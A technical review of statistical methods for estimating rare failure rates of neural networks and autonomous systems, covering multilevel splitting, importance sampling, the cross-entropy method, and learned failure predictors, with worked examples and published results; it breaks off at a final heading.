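Webb and colleagues began with a network small enough for formal verification. It takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. Verifiers had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties in the verification literature for this network have a counterexample and 328 do not. The test used uniform inputs within each property's limits, with N = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and M = 1,000. For comparison, they also ran random testing with ten billion samples per property.

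Both methods estimated exactly zero for all 328 properties that always hold. Random testing also gave zero for eight of the 172 properties that can be violated, while splitting found a counterexample for all 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for random testing.

The eight missed properties probably fail about once in ten billion inputs or less often, since ten billion draws would otherwise be likely to hit a failure. The experiment confirms that splitting can find these failures, but it can't confirm the estimated probabilities, because there is nothing to check them against. Webb and colleagues studied bias only on properties with a failure probability above about 3 in 10 million, where random testing gives a reliable answer.

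In that range, changing N from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference to the average estimate. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 introduced a bias, which was larger for rarer failures. In theory a larger ρ should reduce the variance, but it also adds levels, and imperfect moves can distort the sample at each one. The effect of the number of steps M is consistent with this explanation. M hardly mattered at ρ = 0.1, where there are few levels, but more steps clearly improved the estimates at the larger values of ρ.

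The next tests used image classifiers with uniform pixel noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values and needed more steps. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate, while random testing with five billion samples took about twenty minutes. The largest network was a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for random testing. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for random testing to work.

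Webb and colleagues describe the variance of their estimates as very low and the error bars as barely visible. The bars show three standard errors of an average over 30 runs, on plots that span many orders of magnitude. A single run varies nearly twice as much as the bars indicate. For the DenseNet, memory limits restricted N to 300, so even with perfect moves the relative error for a failure probability of one in a million would be 42%. An estimate with that error can still distinguish one in a million from one in ten million, which is often all a tester needs.

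### Replacing one input at a time

Webb and colleagues move all N inputs at every level to reduce correlations, including survivors that already score above the threshold. This takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant called "last particle" sampling, which discards only the lowest-scoring input at each step and replaces it with a copy of one of the others. The algorithm then moves the copy by t random steps, keeping its score above that of the discarded input.

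Each step multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N. With ideal moves, the number of steps needed to reach a failure follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/P). Reaching a one-in-a-million failure therefore takes about 13,800 steps on average with N = 1,000, but about 28 with N = 2.

Tit and colleagues used N = 2 in their experiments because they wanted a verdict more than an estimate. The user chooses a critical probability p_c and an acceptable chance α of wrongly passing a network whose failure probability exceeds p_c. The method uses these to calculate a maximum number of steps, and the network passes if no failure has been found by then. For example, if a network fails on one in ten billion inputs, the method takes about 46 steps on average to find a failure with N = 2. The chance that it takes more than 64 is only 1%, so 64 is the limit for α = 0.01. At t = 50, the whole test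 uses about 3,200 runs of the network, while random testing would need 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same claim.

Tit and colleagues estimate that their method takes four orders of magnitude less compute than that of Webb and colleagues, based on comparing a single step with a single level. But the last-particle method takes more steps than splitting takes levels, up to 64 against 10 in this example, so the saving on a complete run is nearer 3,000-fold. The outputs are not equivalent either, because the last-particle method's probability estimate is almost useless with N = 2. When the true failure probability is one in a million, a typical run gives about 5 in a billion.

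For an accurate estimate, one can pool many small runs. *Moving Particles* (2014) gives an unbiased formula for K parallel runs of N inputs each:

P̂ = (1 − 1/(KN))^(total number of steps)

In the ideal case, 500 runs with N = 2 are as precise as one run with N = 1,000, which has an error of about 12% at one in a million. At t = 50 they would use about 700,000 network runs, a seventh as many as the five-million-run example above, with half the error. The 500 runs are independent, so they suit graphics processors, unlike a single last-particle run, whose steps must happen in sequence.

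Perfect moves are a strong assumption when only one other input is available to copy, and results on aircraft collision avoidance give some reason to doubt it. Tit and colleagues tested 45 networks on five properties each and compared their method's verdicts with those of a formal verifier. Their method passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe, and it gave a verdict on six for which the verifier was inconclusive. But it also passed 9 of the 112 cases that the verifier did not certify, and ten repeated runs gave the same result.

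Tit and colleagues say the nine errors occurred because the critical probability, 10⁻⁵⁰, was not low enough. This is hard to believe for networks with only five inputs. If the failures filled a cube with that probability, its sides would be about one ten-billionth of the allowed input range, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can usually resolve. It seems more likely that two walkers taking 40 steps at a time got stuck on a local peak of the severity score. The chance α of a false pass accounts for bad luck under ideal sampling, but not for a walk that never reaches the failures.

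The method scales to large classifiers. With p_c = 10⁻¹⁵, Tit and colleagues tested two standard networks, each on 100 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A test took about 1,000 to 1,500 network runs on average and lasted 15 to 34 seconds. Under uniform noise of radius 0.02, the larger network, ResNet50, passed on 81% of images and the smaller, MobileNet, on 71%.

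### Following the gradient

A random walk chooses its direction at random, but a neural network's gradient can show which small change to the input would raise the severity score fastest. Computing this gradient takes about as much work as a few extra runs. Splitting in its original form can't use it, because the method only checks whether an input's score is above the current level. All inputs above the level are treated equally, so nothing within the allowed region directs the walk toward higher scores.

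*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) replaces the barrier with a gradual penalty. The penalty multiplies the probability density of each input with a negative score s by exp(βs) and leaves the density of failing inputs unchanged. At β = 0, this gives the original input distribution. As β rises, inputs that don't fail lose weight until only failures remain. The failure probability is again a product, with one factor for each increase in β, equal to the average fraction of their weight that inputs keep.

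Since the new density has a slope, the walk can use it. The simplest version is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes

x′ = x + h ∇log π(x) + √(2h) · noise

where π is the current density and h sets the step size. The middle term pushes the input towards higher severity without letting it stray into improbable regions, and the usual accept-or-reject rule corrects for the push. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes several such steps in a row, as if the input were a ball rolling over a landscape after a random shove.

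On a linear problem with a known answer, using the gradient made little difference for a failure probability of one in a million, once the samplers had enough runs. At one in a trillion, it gave clearly better estimates for the same compute, even with each gradient counted as two runs. The gap was larger on an MNIST network, where Webb and colleagues' sampler needed at least 500 steps per level to reach the estimate that the Hamiltonian sampler reached with 10. The reference value on MNIST came from a long run of the Hamiltonian sampler, but all the methods approached it as the number of steps grew.

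With too few steps, Webb and colleagues' sampler gave failure probabilities that were much too low, as one would expect when walkers barely move. Their copies stay bunched just above the current level, so the next level is hardly any higher, and each extra level multiplies the estimate by another 0.1. On one ImageNet photograph and ResNet18, a network with 11 million parameters, the sampler returned zero even at the largest settings tried. That must be wrong, because the gradient-informed samplers found failures for the same image. A tester who gets a very low estimate from splitting should therefore repeat the run with several times as many steps, and distrust the estimate if it rises.

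### Rockets and racing cars

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) had combined a gradual penalty with gradients three years earlier, for simulated vehicles. It also introduced a learned change of coordinates: at each level, the method trains an invertible neural network to map the current samples to an approximately standard Gaussian distribution. A long, curved failure region becomes rounder in the new coordinates, so the walk can cross it more easily. Successive distributions also overlap more, which helps the method estimate the ratio between two levels from samples of both. Training the map needs no extra simulations, and using it adds only about two simulations per input per level.

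For each system, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the mean-square errors they report.

| System | Failure probability | Random testing | Splitting | Gradients only | Gradients and learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
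| Mountain car | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Splitting did well on the rockets, whose 100 inputs describe gusts of wind during landing, and poorly on the cars. In the mountain-car task, a small vehicle has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The task's failure region is thin and strongly curved, which makes it hard for a random walk to explore. It is safer to conclude that splitting was no better than random testing on this task than that it was worse. Random testing appeared to do better, with an error of 49%, but there were only ten trials. The standard formula gives random testing an error of at least 79% at this budget, so the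 49% was probably lucky.

The mountain-car controller had already passed formal verification for every starting position in a range, provided the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million. In the racing task, two agents had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the first was two to three times as likely to have a disastrous run. The true probabilities for the racing task are uncertain because each simulation takes up to a minute and the reference consists of only two million runs.

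The racing simulator also provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a fast statistical model to its results and took gradients from that model. Gradients alone barely improved on splitting in this task, so most of the gain must have come from the learned map.

### Work since 2025

Later work has mostly adapted the severity score or the space where the walk takes place. *SCARCE* learns the score by training a network to place known failures and normal inputs in separate regions. It then scores a new input by how close it is to the failures. In a test on 100 noisy MNIST images with an average failure probability of about 4 in 1,000, conventional subset simulation estimated 9.6 in 1,000. The average error with the learned score was 400 to 500 times smaller. *SCARCE* attributes the overestimate to a badly set threshold that counted some inputs as failures too early.

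This is a useful warning about thresholds but a weak test of rare-event estimation, because plain random testing can already measure failures this common. For an image with a failure probability of 4 in 1,000, it would have an error of about 2% with the same number of runs. The learned score also needs examples of failures to train on, which a tester lacks when failures are extremely rare.

*SCARCE* also has a guarantee that holds at whatever level the user stops. If the measured fractions are not too high on average, then with probability 1 − δ the estimate is never more than 1/δ times the true value. For δ = 0.05, the limit is 20 times the true value. This limits false alarms but does not protect against estimates that are too low, which are more dangerous and are the error that slow-moving walkers produce.

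*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting with gradient-informed steps to the internal activations of small language models, which are continuous even though text is discrete.

Driving simulations show why such methods are needed. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that about 800 million random simulations of a car at an intersection, run over three weeks, produced about 5,000 failures across four scenarios. These failures were needed as a reference for a different kind of sampler, which learns to generate failures directly. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two failure samplers of this general family found failures in a commercial self-driving truck where random testing found none.

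Splitting has also reached industry. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, recommends a method that learns a distribution of traffic scenarios from real data, then applies subset simulation with adaptive random-walk steps. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many dimensions remain a key limitation.

The image experiments suggest that many dimensions are manageable when gradients are available and each run takes a fraction of a second. Driving simulators often have no gradients and run much more slowly. At a minute per simulation, the five million runs in the Gaussian example would take nine and a half years on one machine. A thousand machines would cut this to about three and a half days, but adding more would not help, because each walker must take its steps in sequence.

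## How can deliberately biased tests give an unbiased failure rate?

Importance sampling avoids the long chains of dependent steps that slow splitting down. The tester draws independent inputs from a proposal distribution that makes failures more likely, then weights each failure to correct for that bias. The tests can run on a thousand machines at once because none depends on the result of another.

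### The reweighting identity

Let p(x) be the density of the input distribution and q(x) the density of the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the integral for the failure probability changes nothing:

P = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} w(x) q(x) dx, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q. The tester therefore draws X₁, …, Xₙ from q, runs the system on each, and computes

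P̂ = (1/n) × (sum of w(Xᵢ) over the inputs that failed)

If the proposal produces some failure 1,000 times as often as the input distribution does, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. The identity also holds for discrete inputs, such as text tokens, with probabilities in place of densities.

The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero at every failing input that the input distribution can produce. Unbiased means that the estimate's average over many repetitions of the experiment is P. q(x) can be zero at safe inputs because they add nothing to the sum. If the proposal can never produce some of the failures, the integral leaves them out and the estimate is too low on average.

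The ideal proposal is the input distribution restricted to failures, with density q\*(x) = p(x)/P at failing inputs and zero elsewhere, where P is the failure rate. Every draw then fails and has a weight of exactly P, so a single test gives the exact failure rate. Testers can't use this proposal directly, because computing the weight requires already knowing P. Practical methods try to approximate it, for instance with a failure predictor, a learned model that estimates how likely the system is to fail on each input.

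### 540 tests instead of 100 million

In the Gaussian example, the system fails when the first coordinate reaches 4.75, which has a probability of 1.02 in a million. A simple proposal moves the mean of that coordinate from 0 to 4.75 and leaves everything else alone. The weight is then

w(x) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75 x₁)

Half of the draws fail. A failure at 4.75 has a weight of about 1 in 79,000, and one at 5.75 about 1 in 9 million, so the estimate depends mostly on inputs that only just fail. These are also the failures that the input distribution produces most often.

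The variance of one weighted test, divided by P², is

exp(4.75²) × (area under the bell curve beyond 9.5) / P² − 1 ≈ 5.4

The relative error is therefore √(5.4/n), which falls to 10% at about 540 tests. Random testing needs about 100 million tests to reach the same error. The other coordinates have the same distribution under p and q, so they cancel out of the weight, and 540 tests are enough whether the input has one coordinate or 150,000.

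A proposal that produces more failures is not always better. The Gaussian proposal closest to the ideal (by a measure explained below) has a mean of 4.95 and a standard deviation of only 0.19. About 85% of its draws fail, compared with 50% for the simple shift. But its density falls so quickly that the weights grow without limit further out, and the estimate has infinite variance. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, proved that for failure regions with a flat boundary, this variance is infinite whenever the fitted proposal's variance is less than half that of the original distribution. They suspect that, with enough samples, random testing may even converge faster than this proposal. The simple shift avoids the problem by keeping the original spread.

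### A small error bar around the wrong number

Suppose the system also fails when the first coordinate is below −4.5. This second region has a probability of 3.4 in a million, which raises the true failure probability to 4.4 in a million.

A tester who doesn't know about the second region uses the same proposal, centred on 4.75, which produces a draw below −4.5 about once in 10²⁰ tests. After 540 tests, the estimated failure rate is about 1 in a million, less than a quarter of the true rate, with a reported error of about 10%. After 100 million tests, the estimate is still about 1 in a million, but the reported error has shrunk to 0.02%, which makes the tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

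The estimate is still mathematically unbiased. A draw below −4.5 would have a weight of around 3 × 10¹⁴, which is large enough to bring the average over all possible experiments up to 4.4 in a million, but no real experiment would contain such a draw.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. As failures become rarer, if the number of tests grows only polynomially with the failure threshold, the estimate is close to the probability of the region the proposal covers, and the measured error is misleadingly small. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes an error in the same direction for importance sampling in general. With too few samples, the estimate is very probably well below the true value because the draws that carry most of the weight haven't appeared yet.

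*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that, under fairly general conditions, the number of tests needed is about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. This divergence is the average of ln(q\*(x)/q(x)) over inputs drawn from q\*. For random testing, D is ln(1/P), so e^D is 1/P, or about a million in the original one-region example. For the shifted proposal, D is 1.6 and e^D is about 5. With this many tests, an estimate starts to be roughly right, and reducing the error to 10% takes more.

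With the second region included, D rises to about 35 and e^D to about 2 × 10¹⁵, which is still far too low. Beh and colleagues replaced the formula with the exact condition that n must become large compared with q\*(x)/q(x) at nearly all failures. At a typical failure below −4.5, that ratio is about 10²⁰. D is smaller than this ratio would suggest because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over both regions, including the easy failures on the right.

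Testers can't compute either quantity without already knowing where the failures are, so they usually look at the measured variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this is unsafe: for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the measured variance will very probably fall below it, whatever the problem and even if the estimate is far from converging. They suggest checking what share of the total weight comes from the largest single weight, though they also give an example where this check is misleading. It is also misleading for the two-region system if the tester applies it to the weights of the failures, because the largest weight is only about 0.2% of the total after 5,400 tests.

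A better check here is to run some plain random tests as well. A million of them would have a 97% chance of including at least one failure below −4.5. Once the tester knows about both regions, drawing half the inputs around 4.75 and half around −4.5 gives a 10% error with about 690 tests. However, random tests can't provide this check for failures that occur once in a trillion tests, where importance sampling is most attractive.

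### Fitting a proposal from its own failures

The cross-entropy method looks for a good proposal automatically. The user chooses a family of distributions, such as Gaussians with adjustable means, and the method searches for the member with the smallest divergence D from the ideal. Since the ideal is unknown, it approaches in stages:

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, starting with the input distribution itself.
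2. Find the severity score that the worst fraction ρ of them reach, or use zero if that score is above zero.
3. Take the inputs at or above this level, and weight each by p(x)/q(x) to undo the bias of the current proposal.
4. Fit a new proposal to the weighted inputs. For a Gaussian family, this means taking their weighted mean and, if the spread is adjustable, their weighted covariance.
5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then estimate P with fresh draws from the final proposal.

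In the one-region example with ρ = 0.1, a fixed spread and many samples, the mean moves from 0 to 1.76, 3.32, 4.80 and finally 4.95. This takes four rounds, compared with six levels for splitting, because each new proposal is centred beyond the last level, whereas splitting only cuts the distribution off at that level.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to simulated driving. A car controlled by neural networks drove along about two kilometres of a Californian highway with five other cars. About 500 numbers described each simulation, including the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 weights of the neural network that drove the other cars. That network had learned from recordings of real traffic. The system failed if the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as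 0.14 seconds.

The fitted proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing. Under these proposals, the other cars boxed in the test car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. The gains are much smaller than the 180,000-fold saving in the Gaussian example, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues kept the proposals close to ordinary traffic, letting the mean of each of the 404 weights move by at most 0.01. Larger changes could have made the likelihood ratios numerically unstable and the other drivers unrealistic.

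For a driving policy that relied on laser range-finding, the results at the 0.14-second threshold were as follows:

| Method | Simulations in the final estimate | Failures per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Random testing | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The cross-entropy row leaves out the 500,000 simulations used to fit the proposal (100 rounds of 5,000). If random testing had used all 600,000 simulations, its standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. So at this threshold the fitting took more simulations than it saved. The method did better on a policy that steered from camera images, where the fitting took only 20,000 simulations and the final estimate used 50,000. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, random testing with the same 70,000 simulations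 would have had more than four times the variance.

The cross-entropy estimates may also be too low. Across the two policies and eight thresholds, the cross-entropy estimate is below the largest random-testing estimate seven times, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. We would expect this pattern if the proposals were missing some of the failures, but the results at different thresholds share the same simulations, so they are weaker evidence than independent results would be.

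### Finding every region that matters

The missed-region problem would disappear if the tester could list every region where failures are likely. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) do this for models whose parameters are known. They look for dominating points, each the most likely failing input in its part of the space.

The search begins with the most likely failing input, a₁. With independent standard Gaussian inputs, this is the one nearest the origin. The algorithm then draws a flat boundary through a₁, at right angles to the line from the origin, and removes everything beyond it. A proposal centred on a₁ already handles those failures, because the weight exp(|a₁|²/2 − a₁·x) is no larger at any x beyond the boundary than at a₁. The algorithm next finds the most likely failing input in what remains, and repeats the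 process until no failures are left. In the two-region example, it finds −4.5 first and then 4.75. The final proposal is an equal mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each dominating point, all with the original spread.

Each search must be exhaustive, so Bai and colleagues write it as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. This works for neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. One 0-or-1 variable per unit records which case applies, and the rest of the network is linear. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, needs one such variable for every threshold at which a tree splits the data.

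The number of dominating points can be large even for a small model. Bai and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units to classify telescope images from ten measurements. For noise around one test image, the network had 217 dominating points, while a forest of ten trees had 53. With 50,000 tests per estimate, the confidence intervals for both models were narrow.

As the failure threshold rises, P falls exponentially, but the number of tests needed for a given relative error is guaranteed to grow only polynomially. This guarantee requires Gaussian or Gaussian-mixture inputs, a piecewise linear model, and an optimiser that finishes every search. The last condition is a severe restriction in practice. With equal, independent noise on each input, the first search alone must find the nearest failure, a problem formal verifiers have difficulty solving on large networks.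 A tester who can complete all 217 searches could have verified the network, so the method is better seen as adding a probability to verification than as replacing it.

### Giving up the estimate for a bound

A driving simulator has no list of weights to put into an optimiser, so Arief and colleagues accept an upper bound on P instead of an unbiased estimate. Their method, Deep-PrAE, relies on a property they call orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input fails, any input at least as extreme in every coordinate also fails. So if an input is safe, everything in the box between it and the origin is safe too.

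In the first stage, the tester runs the system on a batch of inputs and draws a box for each safe one. Everything outside the boxes counts as a possible failure. In the two-region example, suppose the most extreme safe inputs found so far are 4.6 and −3.9. The possible failures are then all inputs above 4.6 or below −3.9, with a total probability of 50 in a million. This is 11 times the true value, but overestimating is the safer error. Poor exploration of the left side makes this bound looser, whereas it made the ordinary importance sampling estimate too low.

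With many coordinates, the boxes form a ragged shape that can have thousands of dominating points. Deep-PrAE smooths this shape by training a ReLU network to separate safe inputs from failures, then adjusting the network's threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. The second stage finds the dominating points of this learned failure region and estimates the region's probability by importance sampling. This stage runs only the learned network, so it needs no more simulations of the real system.

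With a chosen confidence, the result is guaranteed to be no more than a small fraction below the true P. This holds even if the learned network is poor, though the bound is then loose. The guarantee requires monotonicity, a known input distribution with thin tails, and some technical conditions on the learned region.

Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a two-dimensional system with failure probabilities down to around 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two dominating points and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported error below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two Gaussians did well, but choosing two requires knowing roughly how many regions there are. Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were always above the true value. On a ten-step random walk, they were at most 2.5 times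 too high.

Their most realistic test was a simulated car following another car whose driver made 15 random throttle changes in a minute. They calculate that Deep-PrAE would need 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for random testing. But their evidence for monotonicity was a set of plots that varied only five of the 15 inputs, two at a time, with the others held fixed. The assumption is plausible here, since harder braking by the car in front should make a crash more likely. It is much less plausible for pixel noise, where changing every pixel further can turn a wrong answer back into a right one. The upper bound is not guaranteed if monotonicity fails.

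### Does importance sampling fail in high dimensions?

In the Gaussian example, 540 tests were enough in any number of dimensions, although researchers often say that importance sampling scales poorly with dimension. Beh and colleagues prove something similar for the best-fitting Gaussian proposal. When the failure region has a flat boundary, the proposal's divergence D from the ideal approaches about 0.42 as failures become rarer, regardless of the number of dimensions.

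This result assumes that the tester knows which way to shift the mean. Suppose the fitted mean is correct in the first coordinate but off by a total distance ℓ in the others. The average squared weight is then e^(ℓ²) times as large. The number of tests needed for 10% accuracy rises from 540 to about 1,600 when ℓ = 1, 35,000 when ℓ = 2, and five million when ℓ = 3.

Fitting the mean from m independent failures in d dimensions gives an error of about √(d/m), so the tester needs roughly one failing input per dimension to keep that error near 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would therefore require about 150,000 failures before the final estimate can begin. Fitting a full covariance matrix as well would require estimating 11 billion numbers. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) lists the number of samples needed for the mean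 and covariance among the main weaknesses of the cross-entropy method.

If only a few directions affect failure, the tester can fit the proposal in those directions and leave the rest unchanged, as *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) does. The tester can also use gradients to move towards a likely failure without first collecting many others. O'Kelly and colleagues left methods that scale better with dimension to future work, and four of these researchers later developed neural bridge sampling, a gradient-based method (Sinha and colleagues).

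Curved failure regions cause a different problem that knowing one direction doesn't solve. Arief and colleagues tested a system that fails anywhere outside a five-dimensional ball, so every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point. Cross-entropy mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 Gaussians all underestimated the true failure probability of about one in 100 million, even though their reported errors were small. Adding Gaussians reduced the underestimate but did not eliminate it, and the number needed to cover a ball's surface grows rapidly with dimension. Beh and colleagues' result covers only flat boundaries, and they leave open whether a single Gaussian can do nearly as well for other shapes.

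## Can a learned model predict where a system will fail?

Splitting and the cross-entropy method both rely on a severity score to rank the tests the system passed. Some tests show only whether the system failed, so these methods have nothing to rank until they find a failure. A failure predictor can instead learn from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same system.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind developed this idea. They tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In their Humanoid task, a simulated body with 21 joint movements must stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. In their Driving task, a simulated car fails if it hits a wall. An episode is one run from start to finish.

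### Chosen starts and uncontrolled luck

Each episode begins with an initial condition X, which the tester can choose. For Humanoid this is a standing pose, and for Driving it is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. The outcome also depends on other randomness, Z, in the agent and its environment, which the tester can neither choose nor observe. The same start can therefore lead to a failure in one episode and a success in the next. Let C be 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. The chance of failure from start x is

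f(x) = P(C = 1 | X = x)

and the overall failure probability P is the average of f(X) over the input distribution. A failure predictor is a learned estimate of f.

A tester who knew f exactly and wanted only one failure should repeatedly run the start with the highest f. A learned predictor may be wrong about which start that is, so Uesato and colleagues varied the starts they tried. They drew 1,000 random starts for Driving, or 10,000 for Humanoid, and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted f. If the agent succeeded, they drew a new batch. This saves time because the predictor can score a start much faster than a simulator can run an episode.

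### Why the square root?

Estimating P requires importance sampling, with a proposal distribution q over starts and weights w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The best q is the one that gives the smallest variance. One test contributes w(X)C. Since C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, and its average at start x is f(x). The mean square of one test is therefore

E[(w(X)C)²] = ∫ (p(x)²/q(x)²) f(x) q(x) dx = ∫ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) dx

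The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit for this integral:

∫ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) dx ≥ (∫ p(x) √f(x) dx)²

The two sides are equal only when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so this is the best proposal. In a deterministic system, f(x) is always 0 or 1, so √f(x) = f(x) and the best proposal is proportional to p(x)f(x), which samples only failures.

Suppose 1% of starts are hard, with a 1 in 100 chance of failure, and the other 99% are easy, with a 1 in a million chance. The overall failure probability is then 101 in a million, and random testing needs about 990,000 episodes to estimate it to within 10%. The square-root rule divides the tests almost equally between hard and easy starts and needs about 39,000 episodes for the same accuracy.

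Weighting starts by f itself would put 99% of the tests on hard starts, but it would take 990,000 episodes, exactly as many as random testing. Failures on easy starts would be very rare, and each would count as 101 failures, so the estimate would jump whenever one appeared. Weighting by f also saves no episodes over random testing in any other system where every start has some chance of failing. A search for a single failure can ignore the easy starts completely and should succeed in about 100 episodes.

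Uesato and colleagues draw from the square-root proposal by rejection sampling:

1. Draw a start from the input distribution.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's estimate of f. Otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Run the agent on the accepted start, and record 1/√f(x) if it fails or 0 if it succeeds.
4. After many episodes, average the recorded numbers, then multiply by the average of √f over a large fresh sample of starts.

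Only step 3 requires running an episode. In the example, the sampler accepts about one start in 500, but rejecting the others takes little computation. A failure on a hard start counts as 0.02 of a failure, and one on an easy start as 2. If the predictor is wrong, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average, provided the predictor never assigns zero to a start that can fail. The tester can replace the square root with another power of f. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a higher power may work better when the predictor overestimates f, and a lower one when it underestimates f.

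### Learning from weaker agents

The predictor needs examples of failures to learn from. A typical trained Humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, and its training took fewer than 300,000, so collecting even three failures from the trained agent would, on average, take more episodes than training did. But the agent had failed much more often earlier in training, and those episodes were already recorded.

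Uesato and colleagues call their solution a continuation approach. For each training episode, they recorded the start x, the outcome, and a description θ of the agent at the time. θ included how far training had progressed and, for Humanoid, how much random noise training added to the agent's actions. They trained the predictor to estimate the chance of failure from x and θ together, leaving out the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often. To test the finished agent, they set θ to its final value.

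A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the chance of failure factorises as

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

where g describes how hard the start is and h how weak the agent is. If an earlier agent fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may still get h badly wrong for the finished agent, because it has so few examples of that agent failing, but this does little harm. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant doesn't change which start ranks highest. In the estimate of P, the constant cancels between steps 3 and 4.

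Real agents will not factorise so neatly. The method's main assumption is that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. If a half-trained humanoid falls whenever it starts in a crouch, the predictor will learn to pick crouches, which does not help if the finished agent falls only when its feet start too close together. A neural network can learn that different starts are dangerous at different stages of training, but only if the training records contain enough such failures.

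### Thirty-three episodes instead of 110,000

The table shows how many episodes each method needed. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are for getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

| Task | Method | Finding one failure | Estimating the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Random testing | 110,000 | 510,000 |
| Humanoid | Failure predictor | 33 | 15,000 |
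| Driving | Random testing | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Driving | Failure predictor | 5 | 750 |

The median saving was about 3,100-fold on Humanoid and 198-fold on Driving for finding a failure, but only 34-fold and about 14-fold for estimating the failure rate. A search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for all the failures in their right proportions. Coming within a factor of three of the true rate is a loose target. If the true rate is 9 in a million, any estimate from 3 to 27 in a million counts as a success.

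The time savings were smaller too, because the predictor has to be trained. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a Humanoid failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was about 61 times as fast. On Driving it was 27 times as fast. These gains are still large, and a tester has to train the predictor only once. However, the method needs the developer's training records, which an outside tester may not have.

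Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the Humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. With the predictor, the same procedure chose a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so simply picking the last version would not have been a good method.

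They did not compare the predictor with splitting or the cross-entropy method because, they argued, a yes-or-no signal gives those methods too little information. That is true of the signal they used, but they defined a Humanoid failure by the height of the head, so the lowest head height in each episode could have served as a severity score. It is unclear how much of the predictor's advantage would remain against a method that used this score.

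### Could the predictor miss some failures?

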